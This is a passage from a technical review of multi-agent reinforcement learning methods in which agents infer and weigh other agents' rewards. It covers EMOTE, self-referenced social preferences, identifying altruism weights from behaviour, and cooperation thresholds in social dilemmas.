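The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, the network could generate any state that would make the learner go left. At δ = 1, it would leave the state unchanged, and the learner would project its own values onto the other agent, much as in Empathic DQN. High values of δ worked well because they made the network reproduce walls and floors accurately.

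The learner then obtains the other agent's reward from the same rearranged Bellman equation that Klein and colleagues used:

r̂_other = Q(s_e, a) − γ · max Q(s_e′, a′)

Here s_e′ is the translation of the other agent's next state. EMOTE avoids the ambiguity in Klein and colleagues' scores by taking its scores from a Q-function that the learner has trained on real rewards. This is why Senadeera and colleagues say that EMOTE infers a unique reward function.

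However, the uniqueness depends on assuming that everything one agent values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. Suppose a green pellet is worth 10 to the learner and a red one is worth only 1 to the other agent. If the other agent has no better option, it will walk to red pellets just as it would if they were worth 10, and EMOTE will estimate their value at about 10. In the door example, A would decide whether B gains 10 or 0.01 by assuming that B is like A.

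### How EMOTE performed

Senadeera and colleagues tested two versions of EMOTE, one that translates the other agent's view cell by cell and one that translates the whole view as an image. In the first game, the learner and two other agents each collect pellets of their own colour. The learner gains nothing from the others' pellets but may step on them as a shortcut, which uses them up. Its objective weights its own reward by b and the sum of the other two agents' rewards by 1 − b, so λ = (1 − b)/b for each of them.

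A selfish learner consumed an average of 2.38 of the first agent's pellets and 1.66 of the second's, and won 95% of games. Both versions of EMOTE won 93%. One consumed 1.88 and 1.25 pellets, and the other 1.75 and 1.08. But an older form of inverse reinforcement learning, based on relative entropy, did nearly as well, consuming 1.90 and 1.26 pellets and winning 94% of games. The margins of error on the pellets are around 0.3, so these results don't show that EMOTE leads to more considerate behaviour than the older method.

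The other four games compare EMOTE with the method that the sympathy-based agent originally used to infer rewards. In the two assistive games, the learner can open a door by stepping on a button, for a penalty of 1. The door traps the other agent in the first game and one of its pellets in the second. In the two adversarial games, the other agent can kill the learner, which gives the learner a penalty of 50. Stepping on a button temporarily reverses their roles, and the learner then receives a reward of 10 for harming the other agent. In Adversarial 1 the other agent also collects pellets, while in Adversarial 2 its only goal is to harm the learner.

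| Game | Proportion of games | Selfish | Sympathy-based | EMOTE, by cell | EMOTE, whole view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1 | Learner opens the door | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| | Learner wins | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Assistive 2 | Learner opens the door | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| | Learner wins | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1 | Learner harms the other | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
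| | Learner wins | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial 2 | Learner harms the other | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | Learner wins | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Many of these figures have margins of error of about 0.15, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In Adversarial 2, the EMOTE learners harmed the other agent in 17 to 19 fewer games out of 100 than the selfish learner, but they also won 26 to 29 fewer. As with the robot and the cat, harming the other agent would have removed the danger. In this game, the learner was also sparing an agent whose only goal was to harm it. Concern for the other agent reduced wins much less in Adversarial 1, where the EMOTE learners harmed it in 26 to 33 fewer games out of 100 than the selfish learner and won only 5 or 6 fewer.

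EMOTE won more often than the sympathy-based agent in both adversarial games. Senadeera and colleagues think the sympathy-based agent did badly because of the factor L, which scales the inferred rewards to the same absolute total as the learner's own. In Adversarial 1, its inferred penalties for taking a step and for pressing the button were so large that little of the total remained for anything else. EMOTE doesn't need L because its estimates are already on the learner's scale.

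In Assistive 2, EMOTE opened the door more than twice as often as the sympathy-based agent, though still in only about 40% of games. Some of this improvement may come from a mistake by the Imagination Network, which sometimes translated the button into one of the learner's own pellets, as if the other agent wanted the button itself. The button is in front of the door, and the other agent often walks towards the door to reach its pellet. Senadeera and colleagues also tried a handwritten translation that swapped the pellet colours and hid the button, which ruled out this mistake. With that translation, the agent opened the door in only 19% of games. The 2023 version offers a different explanation. EMOTE usually turned the learner's pellets into bare floor, whereas the handwritten rule turned them into the other agent's pellets. The learner had seen much more floor, so it could value floor more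 accurately.

Senadeera and colleagues say EMOTE would fail if the other agent had more complex goals than the learner, because the learner would have nothing to translate them into. It would also fail if the goals were of different kinds, as when the learner collects items and the other agent explores, because there may be no counterparts. They expect it to work for opposing football players, or for a robot that vacuums alongside one that mops. EMOTE also requires the other agent to have a fixed policy and the learner to see what the other agent sees, and it needs a separate Imagination Network for each agent it models.

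### Judging events instead of positions

A value function depends on both an agent's rewards and how it will act later. Mohamed and colleagues separate the two. In their method, which they call self-referenced social preferences, every agent trains a model to predict the rewards it receives from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies this model to the other agents' experiences. If eating an apple gave it a reward of 1, it counts a reward of 1 for another agent whenever that agent eats an apple. This requires the same events to bring every agent the same reward, but it assumes nothing about how well the others act, so all the agents can learn at once.

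During training, every agent receives the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. Each observation is centred on the agent that made it, so an agent can use one model for all of them. An agent that spends all its time on an unrewarded job might forget what rewards look like. To prevent this, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and keeps training its model on them.

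A single reward is weak evidence of which agents are doing well, so each agent keeps a running total of every other agent's estimated rewards, with older rewards counting for less over time. Mohamed and colleagues use these totals in two ways.

The reward route adds a social term to the agent's own reward. For a benevolent agent, this gives

r_own + α · (average of the other agents' running totals)

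This is a mixed objective, but α is smaller than λ because each reward stays in the running total for many steps. If the total kept 97% of its value at each step, each apple would count about 33 times, and an α of 0.01 would correspond to a λ of about 0.33, divided among all the other agents. Other versions use inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others, or social value orientation, which sets a ratio between its own outcome and theirs.

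The policy-update route leaves the agent's reward alone. Each agent has a critic, a value function V that predicts the return from a given position. Normally, an agent makes an action more likely if things then go better for it than its critic predicted. With the policy-update route, it also takes into account how things went for each of the others:

score = r̂_other − V(the other's old position) + γ · V(the other's new position)

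If an agent eats the last apples in a patch, its neighbour receives nothing, and the first agent's critic lowers its estimate of the value of the neighbour's position from 5 to 3. With γ = 0.99, the score is 0 − 5 + 2.97 = −2.03, so the agent becomes less likely to strip a patch again. A benevolent agent adds α times the average of these scores to its own score. It first standardises the scores, so α can't be converted to λ without knowing how widely each score varies. Mohamed and colleagues note that this procedure doesn't correspond to maximising any fixed objective. It is a rule for assigning credit to actions, although it serves the same purpose as a mixed objective.

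The reward route can include a look-ahead that adds the critic's value of the other agent's next position to the running total. Without it, an agent that has just cleaned a river seems to be doing badly, even though it will soon have apples to eat. The look-ahead partly restores Empathic DQN's assumption, because the agent values another's position by what it would expect to earn there itself.

### Three social dilemmas

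Mohamed and colleagues tested their learners in three games. Yang, Li and colleagues invented Escape Room, the game with the lever and the door, in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020). In the original version, any change of position carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that tries the door too early is also penalised.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Clean Up. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apples to grow, so no agent can earn a reward until one of them removes some of the waste. For comparison, Mohamed and colleagues use the inequity-averse learner from the same paper, which has access to the other agents' true rewards.

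In Commons Harvest, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and not at all once a patch is empty. Each agent can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of the agent it hits by 50. The game is from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which found that learning can reduce returns because agents that are too good at harvesting use up the apples.

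Escape Room and Clean Up had five agents, and Commons Harvest had seven. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings using a few runs, then trained each learner eight more times from scratch. The table shows the average collective return, with the return of the poorest agent in brackets.

| Learner | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
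| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Benevolent, estimates, policy-update route | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Benevolent, estimates, reward route | 0 (0) | 1,512 (0) | −1,604 (−522) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimates, reward route with look-ahead | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |

In Escape Room, the best possible total is 17, and agents with estimated rewards can reach it. An agent that has been through the open door has learned that it is worth 10, so it recognises the benefit when another agent goes through. The benevolent agents that used the reward route without the look-ahead earned nothing. They never pulled the lever, so they never reached the open door or learned that it was rewarding.

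Mohamed and colleagues also varied the number of agents from two to twelve. At every size, at least one of their 16 variants reached the optimum, but with five or more agents only two or three did. The benevolent policy-update learner achieved 93% of the optimum with five agents, 69% with ten and 0% with twelve. It averages its scores over all the other agents, so in a large group the effect of its actions on any one of them is hard to detect.

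Whenever the group escaped, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever. To spread the penalty, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns over roughly the last 100 episodes and gave less weight to an agent's gains if it had been ahead. With inequity-averse agents, the worst-off agent then earned 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell to about 13. The agents shared the job but did not arrange whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time. In a test with benevolent agents, a shared record of true returns did no better, which suggests that the problem was coordination rather than inaccurate estimates.

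In Clean Up, the benevolent agents with true rewards gathered 1,530 apples, but their poorest member got none. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples. A different true-reward learner, with a setting chosen for fairness, averaged 1,710 apples, but its results varied widely and its poorest agent also got none. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards gathered 1,353, about 12% fewer than the benevolent agents, and shared them almost equally. Their poorest member had 252 apples, compared with an average of 271.

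Estimating rewards isn't what made the inequity-averse agents share, because the benevolent agents that used the reward route also estimated rewards and still left their poorest member with nothing. It's also unclear whether estimates work better than true rewards for inequity-averse agents. Agents with estimates gathered 1,353 apples, compared with 964 for those with true rewards, but only the agents with estimates had a look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues found that the look-ahead doubled these agents' total, so without it they would have gathered roughly 700 apples, fewer than the agents with true rewards. The look-ahead matters because agents that dislike being ahead will stop eating if those who clean seem to be falling behind. A fairer comparison would give both groups the look-ahead.

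In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents clearly did better with true rewards, with a total of 657 compared with 416 for the best learner that used estimates. The highest total, 744, came from agents with true rewards and social value orientation. Mohamed and colleagues say that rewards are hardest to estimate in this game. The reward model relies on image features that the agent learned for choosing actions, and the 50-point penalty for being hit dominates its training. The large negative totals in the table can only come from agents firing at each other, and they varied greatly between runs.

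The larger harvests did not help everyone. With true rewards, one benevolent agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. In both benevolent groups that harvested more than the selfish agents, the poorest member had less than the poorest selfish agent. Agents that ignored the others and only rescaled their own reward gathered 302 apples, and their poorest member had 31, more than the poorest member had under any of the social preferences.

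Mohamed and colleagues conclude that benevolence is safer in the policy update and that inequity aversion belongs in the reward. In the policy update, inequity aversion only changes how much weight each agent's score gets, so it doesn't penalise an agent for being ahead. Inequity-averse agents trained this way never escaped the Escape Room.

### Accurate rewards and misleading values

In all of these experiments, the agents could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, the inequity-averse agents gathered no apples in Clean Up with the look-ahead and 111 without it. The look-ahead caused this failure, not the reward estimates, whose correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99. Agents with true rewards also gathered no apples with the look-ahead, but 573 without it.

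An agent can misjudge the value of another agent's view, which may show a part of the map it has never seen from that position. If it wrongly concludes that it is ahead, it stops eating. Giving the agents memory helped only partly, raising the total to about 400. The same problem could affect Empathic DQN, which relies entirely on the learner's own value estimate for the other agent's position. Bussmann and colleagues tested the method with swapped views supplied by the program.

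The benevolent agents that used the policy-update route coped much better. They gathered about 1,280 apples with the small window, as many as with the full view, and 1,725 with memory. They also use the critic's values, but an error in those values only adds noise to the credit an action receives, and doesn't create a gap between the agents that they then try to close.

### When others have different tastes

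All three designs assume that others value what the learner values, or something equivalent. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. An agent with a model of its own reward can't detect the difference, because it judges every apple by what the apple would be worth to itself.

The agents with estimated rewards did well. Under benevolence, their poorest member earned 101, compared with 1 for agents with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, the figures were 224 and 117. But the agents with true rewards could see that some agents valued apples more than others, and they didn't act on it. In every group, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. The experiment therefore can't show what agents lose by not knowing about the difference, as Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest repeating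 it with inequity-averse agents that have true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead.

The difference in tastes was also mild. It only halved or doubled λ, and every agent was still right that the others wanted apples. If apples made some agents ill, an agent that judged by its own reward would get the sign wrong and try to feed them apples. EMOTE could in principle handle this case by translating apples into something the learner avoids, if such a thing exists.

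Psychologists have long argued that people also judge others by their own preferences, overestimating how many share them. They call this the false consensus effect. The evidence is mixed. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's. If people project their own preferences, the values behind their choices should correlate with those behind their predictions. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.20, and none was statistically significant. There was no sign of a strong tendency to project, though a study of this size could miss a weak one.

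An agent can also base its model of another agent on itself without assuming that the two are the same. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each agent's model of its partner has the same structure as its model of itself, but the agent uses the history of play to estimate the partner's characteristics, including how readily the partner cooperates and returns favours and how much it cares about others.

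Each agent weights its own expected payoff by 1 − w and its partner's by w. Learning about the partner led to cooperation when w was high enough, but not when w was 0. However, the agents already have a table of both players' payoffs, so they don't have to infer what their partner wants for itself, only how it behaves and how much it cares about them.

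## Can an observer separate what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others?

Suppose an observer sees A open the door for B. A may have accepted a loss of 1 because it cares about B, who gains 10. But A would do the same if it enjoyed opening doors and cared nothing for B. The two explanations lead to different predictions when A has a partner who gains nothing from an open door. A will leave the door shut if it cares about its partner, but keep opening it if it enjoys the job.

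The ghost and the pellet collectors in the earlier experiments cared only about themselves, so their behaviour reflected only their own rewards. When agents care about one another, an observer has to estimate both each agent's own reward and its λ from the same actions.

### Rewards that cancel out

Even the behaviour of a purely selfish agent fits many reward functions. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the best policy as it was. Apart from rescaling, one such change is potential-based shaping, which gives each state s an arbitrary number φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

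γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose B wants something behind a door, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 10 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. B then receives an extra 9 when the door opens and loses 1 at every later step while it stays open. After discounting, these losses add up to 9 and cancel the gain. If someone shuts the door, B loses 10 at that step, and the total is still zero. B has no reason to behave differently, so an observer can't tell whether its reward includes these extra amounts. Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment.

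Observers can reduce this ambiguity by watching the same agent in several tasks, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work. The problem is harder with several agents. According to *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recordings of social behaviour, observers can't identify a unique set of rewards in general Markov games without further assumptions. The method in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) therefore constructs the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. A helper could average over such a set, much as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate agent does with its list of possible rewards.

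### Watching an agent with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis reduce the ambiguity by changing an agent's partners instead of its task. In their model, agent i maximises its own reward r_i plus λ_i times r̄_others, the average of the others' own rewards. An agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action, and it has the same λ towards everyone. The agents sometimes make mistakes. In equilibrium, each chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value given how the others usually behave. Here β measures how consistently an agent picks the better action and has nothing to do with the weights on rewards. Taking logarithms gives

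(1/β) · log P(a | s) = r_i(s, a) + λ_i · r̄_others(s) + γ · (expected V_i of the next state) − V_i(s)

The observer can estimate the left side from behaviour, but everything on the right is hidden. The term with λ_i doesn't depend on the action a, because all the agents move at once and none can change what the others earn in that step. Concern for others therefore affects an agent's choice only through the value of the next state, and shaping makes errors in that value undetectable.

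Villin and Dimitrakakis first prove that even an observer who knows every agent's λ can recover the agents' own rewards only up to shaping. In this model, the observer has to attach the extra reward from shaping to the agent's action, based on where that action usually leads with the agent's current partners.

Suppose the door opens only if B pushes it while A holds down a release, and A always does so. An observer could explain B's pushing with a reward of 9 for each push at the shut door and −1 for each step with the door open. Suppose B is then paired with C, who rarely holds the release. If B received 9 for each push, it would keep pushing even if the door stayed shut. But if B only wants what is behind the door, pushing is worth much less with C than with A. An observer who sees B with both partners can rule out reward functions that explain its behaviour with only one of them.

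The rank condition specifies how much the partners' behaviour must differ between groups. B's partners are part of its environment because they affect where its actions lead. In a game with 512 states, an observer who watches B in two groups has two unknown value functions with 512 numbers each. The condition holds if B's actions have such different consequences in the two groups that the observer can adjust these 1,024 numbers only by a constant. It fails if B's partners behave the same way in both groups.

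If the condition holds for one agent and the observer knows λ, the remaining error in that agent's own reward can vary between states but not between actions. For a selfish agent, this error is a constant. If the condition holds for every agent, the observer can recover each agent's own reward up to a constant, which matters only if an agent can make the episode longer or shorter.

The main theorem is that hiding λ adds no further ambiguity. If every agent appears in two groups that satisfy the condition, the observer can identify each λ exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. Three groups can be enough when there is one more agent than the game has places for. For example, three agents can form three different pairs for a two-player game.

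The proof covers how an observer could be wrong about λ and still explain an agent's behaviour. If the agent's λ is 0.5 but the observer thinks it is 1, the observer has to change something else to explain the same behaviour.

- Changing the agent's value function doesn't work, because it can shift only by a constant, whereas the others' rewards vary from state to state.
- Changing the agent's own reward doesn't work, because the necessary correction would differ between groups.
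- Halving the others' rewards would offset the mistake for this agent. But the others would then have less to gain from choosing well, so they should choose more randomly than they do.

This last step requires the observer to know β and all the agents to have the same β, because the observer infers the size of an agent's rewards from how consistently the agent pursues them. If A is actually twice as consistent as B, an observer who assumes they are equally consistent will estimate B's rewards relative to A's at half their true size, and A's λ towards B at twice its true value. The theorem therefore makes the agents' rewards comparable by assumption. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) proves that an observer can recover both rewards and consistency in competitive games under a similar rank condition, but the proof fixes the overall size of the reward weights in advance.

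### Estimating λ from limited data

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agents' policies exactly. In practice, an observer sees only a limited number of moves and can't easily check the rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore developed two Bayesian methods, which start with a prior distribution over the rewards and λ and update it using the observed behaviour of all the groups.

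The first, Direct Reward Posterior (DRP), proposes a set of rewards and λs, calculates the equilibrium they would produce, and checks how likely the observed moves would be under that equilibrium. DRP is slow because it has to solve the game again for each proposal.

The second, Policy-Oriented Reward Posterior (PORP), first estimates the agents' policies from their moves alone, then looks for rewards and λs that make these policies nearly optimal. One version measures the most that any agent could gain by switching to a better policy (the imitation gap). The other compares each agent's action probabilities with those given by the formula e^(βQ) (the stability gap). This takes less computation because it doesn't require finding a better policy.

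In the main test, three players from a pool of four played random games with 512 states. Their λs ranged from −5 to 5. Each method received 200 runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis compared their methods with Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL) and Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MAAIRL). They adapted MAMQL and MAAIRL to estimate λ and gave them the true β, but neither can learn from more than one group. Random guessing would produce an error of 1.

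| Method | Error in λ, four groups | Error in λ, one group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

PORP with the stability gap had a much smaller error than the two older methods, partly because it used more groups. With one group, its error was 0.352, compared with 0.855 for MAMQL. It was about 16 times faster than DRP when both used four groups.

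These are squared errors, so 0.024 is less precise than it looks. If random guessing means picking any λ between −5 and 5 with equal probability, 0.024 corresponds to a typical error in λ of about 0.6. That is precise enough to distinguish a strongly altruistic agent from a hostile one, but not to distinguish a selfish agent from one that gives others half as much weight as itself.

DRP did surprisingly well with one group, given that the theorem requires two for each agent. The prior may explain this. The true rewards were all 0 or 1, and the prior limited rewards to this range and favoured small values. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior almost uniform, the reward estimates were no better than guesses. DRP was also less reliable in four-player games, where its estimates got worse with more data.

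Both methods had difficulty with agents that behaved almost randomly and with agents that almost never made mistakes. The difficulty with agents that rarely made mistakes fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that an agent's mistakes can reveal how much is at stake in its choices.

### When trying to be kind does harm

Villin and Dimitrakakis then tested whether the estimates were good enough to build a helpful partner. They used a small kitchen modelled on the video game Overcooked, in which two of three chefs worked each shift. One chef was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering soup and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0, so a chef might block a colleague's way to the cooking pot.

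Each method observed 1,000 runs. An AI agent then replaced one of the chefs and maximised that chef's inferred reward plus λ times the remaining chef's inferred reward, with λ set to values between −8 and 8. The remaining chef now pursued only its own true reward. The researchers compared how well this chef did with how well it would have done with a partner that had the same λ but knew the true rewards.

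| Method | Error in own rewards | Error in the remaining chef's value |
|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP, stability gap, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behaviour | – | 0.548 |

With data from all three pairs, PORP produced partners that behaved almost exactly as intended across the whole range of λ, even though its data included no examples of one chef helping another. Most of the improvement came from using data from different pairs, since with one pair its error was 0.330, not far below MAMQL's 0.450.

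With MAMQL, raising the AI's λ didn't make the remaining chef better off, and sometimes made it worse off. Designers who see that the agent is unhelpful might raise λ further, which would not help and could do more harm.

The door with the release shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer has only seen B with A, and has wrongly estimated that B gets a reward of 9 each time it pushes the shut door. A always held down the release, so the door opened and later losses cancelled the estimated reward. Then a new agent replaces A and uses these estimates to try to help B. If it doesn't hold down the release, B may keep pushing and appear to earn another 9 at every step. The new agent therefore keeps the door shut, and a larger λ gives it more reason to do so.

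An observer can also mistake hostility for a preference. Suppose two chefs each have a λ of −0.25, and the observer treats everything they pursue as their own reward. The estimate for the first is then r₁ − 0.25r₂, and the estimate for the second is r₂ − 0.25r₁. An AI agent that replaces the first chef and adds λ times the second estimate to the first will maximise

(1 − 0.25λ) · r₁ + (λ − 0.25) · r₂

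If the designer sets λ to 0.2 to make the AI slightly kind, the weight on the second chef's true reward is −0.05, so the AI is slightly hostile to that chef. At λ = 8, the weight on the first chef's reward is −1, so the AI will try to avoid doing the job it has taken over.

### Caring about everything the other cares about

If B cares about A, an estimate of B's reward based on its behaviour may include some of A's own reward. When A adds this estimate to its objective, A is partly caring about itself through B. If both agents do this and keep updating their estimates, each is trying to maximise an objective that contains the other's whole objective:

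u₁ = r₁ + λu₂
u₂ = r₂ + λu₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = r₁ + λr₂ + λ²u₁, and therefore

u₁ = (r₁ + λr₂) / (1 − λ²)

For λ between 0 and 1, dividing by 1 − λ² only changes the scale, so each agent has the same best policy as if it cared only about the other's own reward. *Taking into account another's preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same result by summing an infinite series of ever smaller effects, which converges as long as the product of the two agents' weights is below 1.

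At λ = 1, there is no finite solution unless r₁ and r₂ sum to zero. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives an example in which both agents' own rewards are 1. Each agent's total would then have to be exactly 1 higher than the other's, which is impossible.

When λ is above 1, the equations have a solution again, but it makes no sense. At λ = 2, u₁ = −(r₁ + 2r₂)/3, so both agents appear to prefer lower rewards for everyone. The economist David Pearce, whom Ray and Vohra quote, explained why this is implausible. If the first agent loses 1, the second loses 2 because it cares about the first, which lowers the first agent's total by a further 4, and so on without limit.

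Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when a larger system of this kind gives each person a unique and well-behaved utility. It does if the weights each person places on everyone else's utility add up to less than 1. In a group of five where everyone weights each of the others equally, this means a weight below a quarter. Bergstrom also extended the theory to infinitely many people, such as an endless series of generations that care about one another.

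In groups of more than two, circular concern changes behaviour even when the equations have a sensible solution. If five agents each put a weight of 0.2 on every other agent's whole objective, solving the equations gives an effective λ of 0.5 on each of the others' own rewards. The effective weight is higher because A cares about C both directly and through its concern for B, who also cares about C.

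The system behaves differently if each agent's two weights add up to one. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) solves this case for two people. If both put a share w on the other's whole objective, the effective λ on the other's own reward is w, not the usual w/(1 − w). An equal split between one's own reward and the other's objective therefore gives the other's own reward only half as much weight as one's own, because part of the other's objective is concern for oneself. The effect is larger if the other person is more altruistic. With shares of 0.5 and 0.9, the first person's effective λ is only 0.1. The equations break down only when both people are completely altruistic, because each objective is then defined only by the other and neither depends on any reward.

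Some decision theorists object that caring about another's whole objective counts the same benefit twice. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together avoids the endless calculation that arises when agents' objectives depend on each other. The answer is consistent, but circular concern still produces extra weight in larger groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid both problems by defining λ as a weight on the others' own rewards.

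### What if the agents misjudge each other?

The theorem also relies on Villin and Dimitrakakis' assumption that the agents know one another's rewards, so it does not cover agents that have to infer them.

If the assumption is wrong, an observer can mistake ignorance for selfishness. Suppose A has a λ of 1 but leaves the door shut because A estimates B's gain at only 0.5. An observer who assumes A knows B would gain 10 will conclude that A's λ is below 0.1. If A thinks opening the door would hurt B, A may even look hostile. Observing A with more partners won't correct this error if A underestimates every partner's rewards by the same factor.

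The assumption that an agent has the same λ towards everyone is also doubtful in a kitchen with personal tensions. If a chef likes one colleague and dislikes another, each new pair gives the observer more evidence but also another λ to estimate.

Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop the assumption that teammates know each other's goals. The observer starts with a list of possible reward functions for each agent. It uses the agents' actions to work out what each might have believed about its teammate at every step, and then infers the rewards that would explain each agent's behaviour given those beliefs.

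Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents, a Medic and an Explorer. The Explorer received rewards for searching, for evacuating victims and for responding to the Medic's calls for help. When the two agents had to learn about each other during the task, the inferred rewards reproduced their behaviour well, but the researchers do not report whether those rewards were correct in this test.

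The other tests, in which the agents knew each other's rewards, show why this matters. The Explorer's true weight on responding to calls was 0.25, but the observer inferred 0.01, 0.26 or 0.62, depending on what it assumed about the Medic. All three sets of inferred rewards produced action probabilities close to the Explorer's own. An observer could therefore have predicted the Explorer's actions fairly well while believing either that the Explorer hardly cared about calls for help or that they were its main concern.

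## How much weight on others' rewards does cooperation need?

An agent that can give up 1 unit of reward to let another gain 10 needs a weight λ of only 0.1 on the other's reward. In most games the calculation is harder, because what an agent gives up and what others gain both depend on what the others do. Researchers can still work out by hand the smallest λ that makes cooperation worthwhile in simple games, but in complicated ones they have to train agents and measure it. Both approaches usually assume that agents know the others' true rewards. An agent that estimates those rewards at half their true size needs twice the λ.

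### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. When a player adds λ times the other's payoff to its own, its choices are worth the following amounts.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
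| Defect | 5 | 1 + λ |

Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5λ exceeds 1 + λ, so λ must be above 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better if 3 + 3λ exceeds 5, so λ must be above 2/3. Each threshold is the reward the player loses by cooperating divided by the reward the other player gains. The player loses 1 and the other gains 4 if the other defects, and the player loses 2 and the other gains 3 if the other cooperates.

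If both players have a λ between 1/4 and 2/3, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. This game is called Chicken. In each of its two stable outcomes, one player cooperates and receives 0 while the other defects and receives 5. Their total of 5 is well above the 2 from mutual defection and close to the maximum of 6, but the defector gets all of it. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random, cooperating with probability (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ). This probability rises from 0 at λ = 1/4 to 2/3 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 2/3.

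The two thresholds coincide in a donation game, where each player can give up some reward to increase the other's. If a player gives up 0.2 and the other gains 1.2, cooperating is worthwhile when λ exceeds 0.2/1.2 = 1/6, whatever the other player does.

The thresholds can also come in the opposite order. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator requires a λ above 1/3, and cooperating with a defector requires one above 1. Between these values, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, which makes the game a stag hunt. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows that, when a lone cooperator receives 0, a stag hunt occurs between the thresholds if the payoff from mutual defection is larger than what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.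 In this example, these amounts are 2 and 1.

### The selfishness level of a game

Apt and Schäfer (2011) turned this kind of threshold into a general measure in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The total includes the player's own payoff, so λ = α/(1 + α). The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 has a selfishness level of 2, which corresponds to the λ of 2/3 found above.

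Apt and Schäfer start from the best outcome and consider every change that would tempt a player. For each change, they divide the player's gain by the fall in total reward, and the largest result is the selfishness level. In terms of λ, the threshold is the player's gain divided by the combined loss of everyone else.

A larger group can lower or raise the threshold. Suppose each of n players can give up c to give every other player b. Apt and Schäfer's formula for this game converts to λ = c/(b(n − 1)). With the donation game's values of b and c, the threshold falls from 1/6 for two players to 1/24 for five, because each act of cooperation now helps four others. In a public goods game, by contrast, players contribute to a fund that is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among them. If the factor is 2, the threshold is 1/4 for three players and 4/9 for ten, and it approaches 1/2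 as the group grows. It rises because a contribution produces the same total benefit however many players there are, but the contributor gets back a smaller share of it in a larger group.

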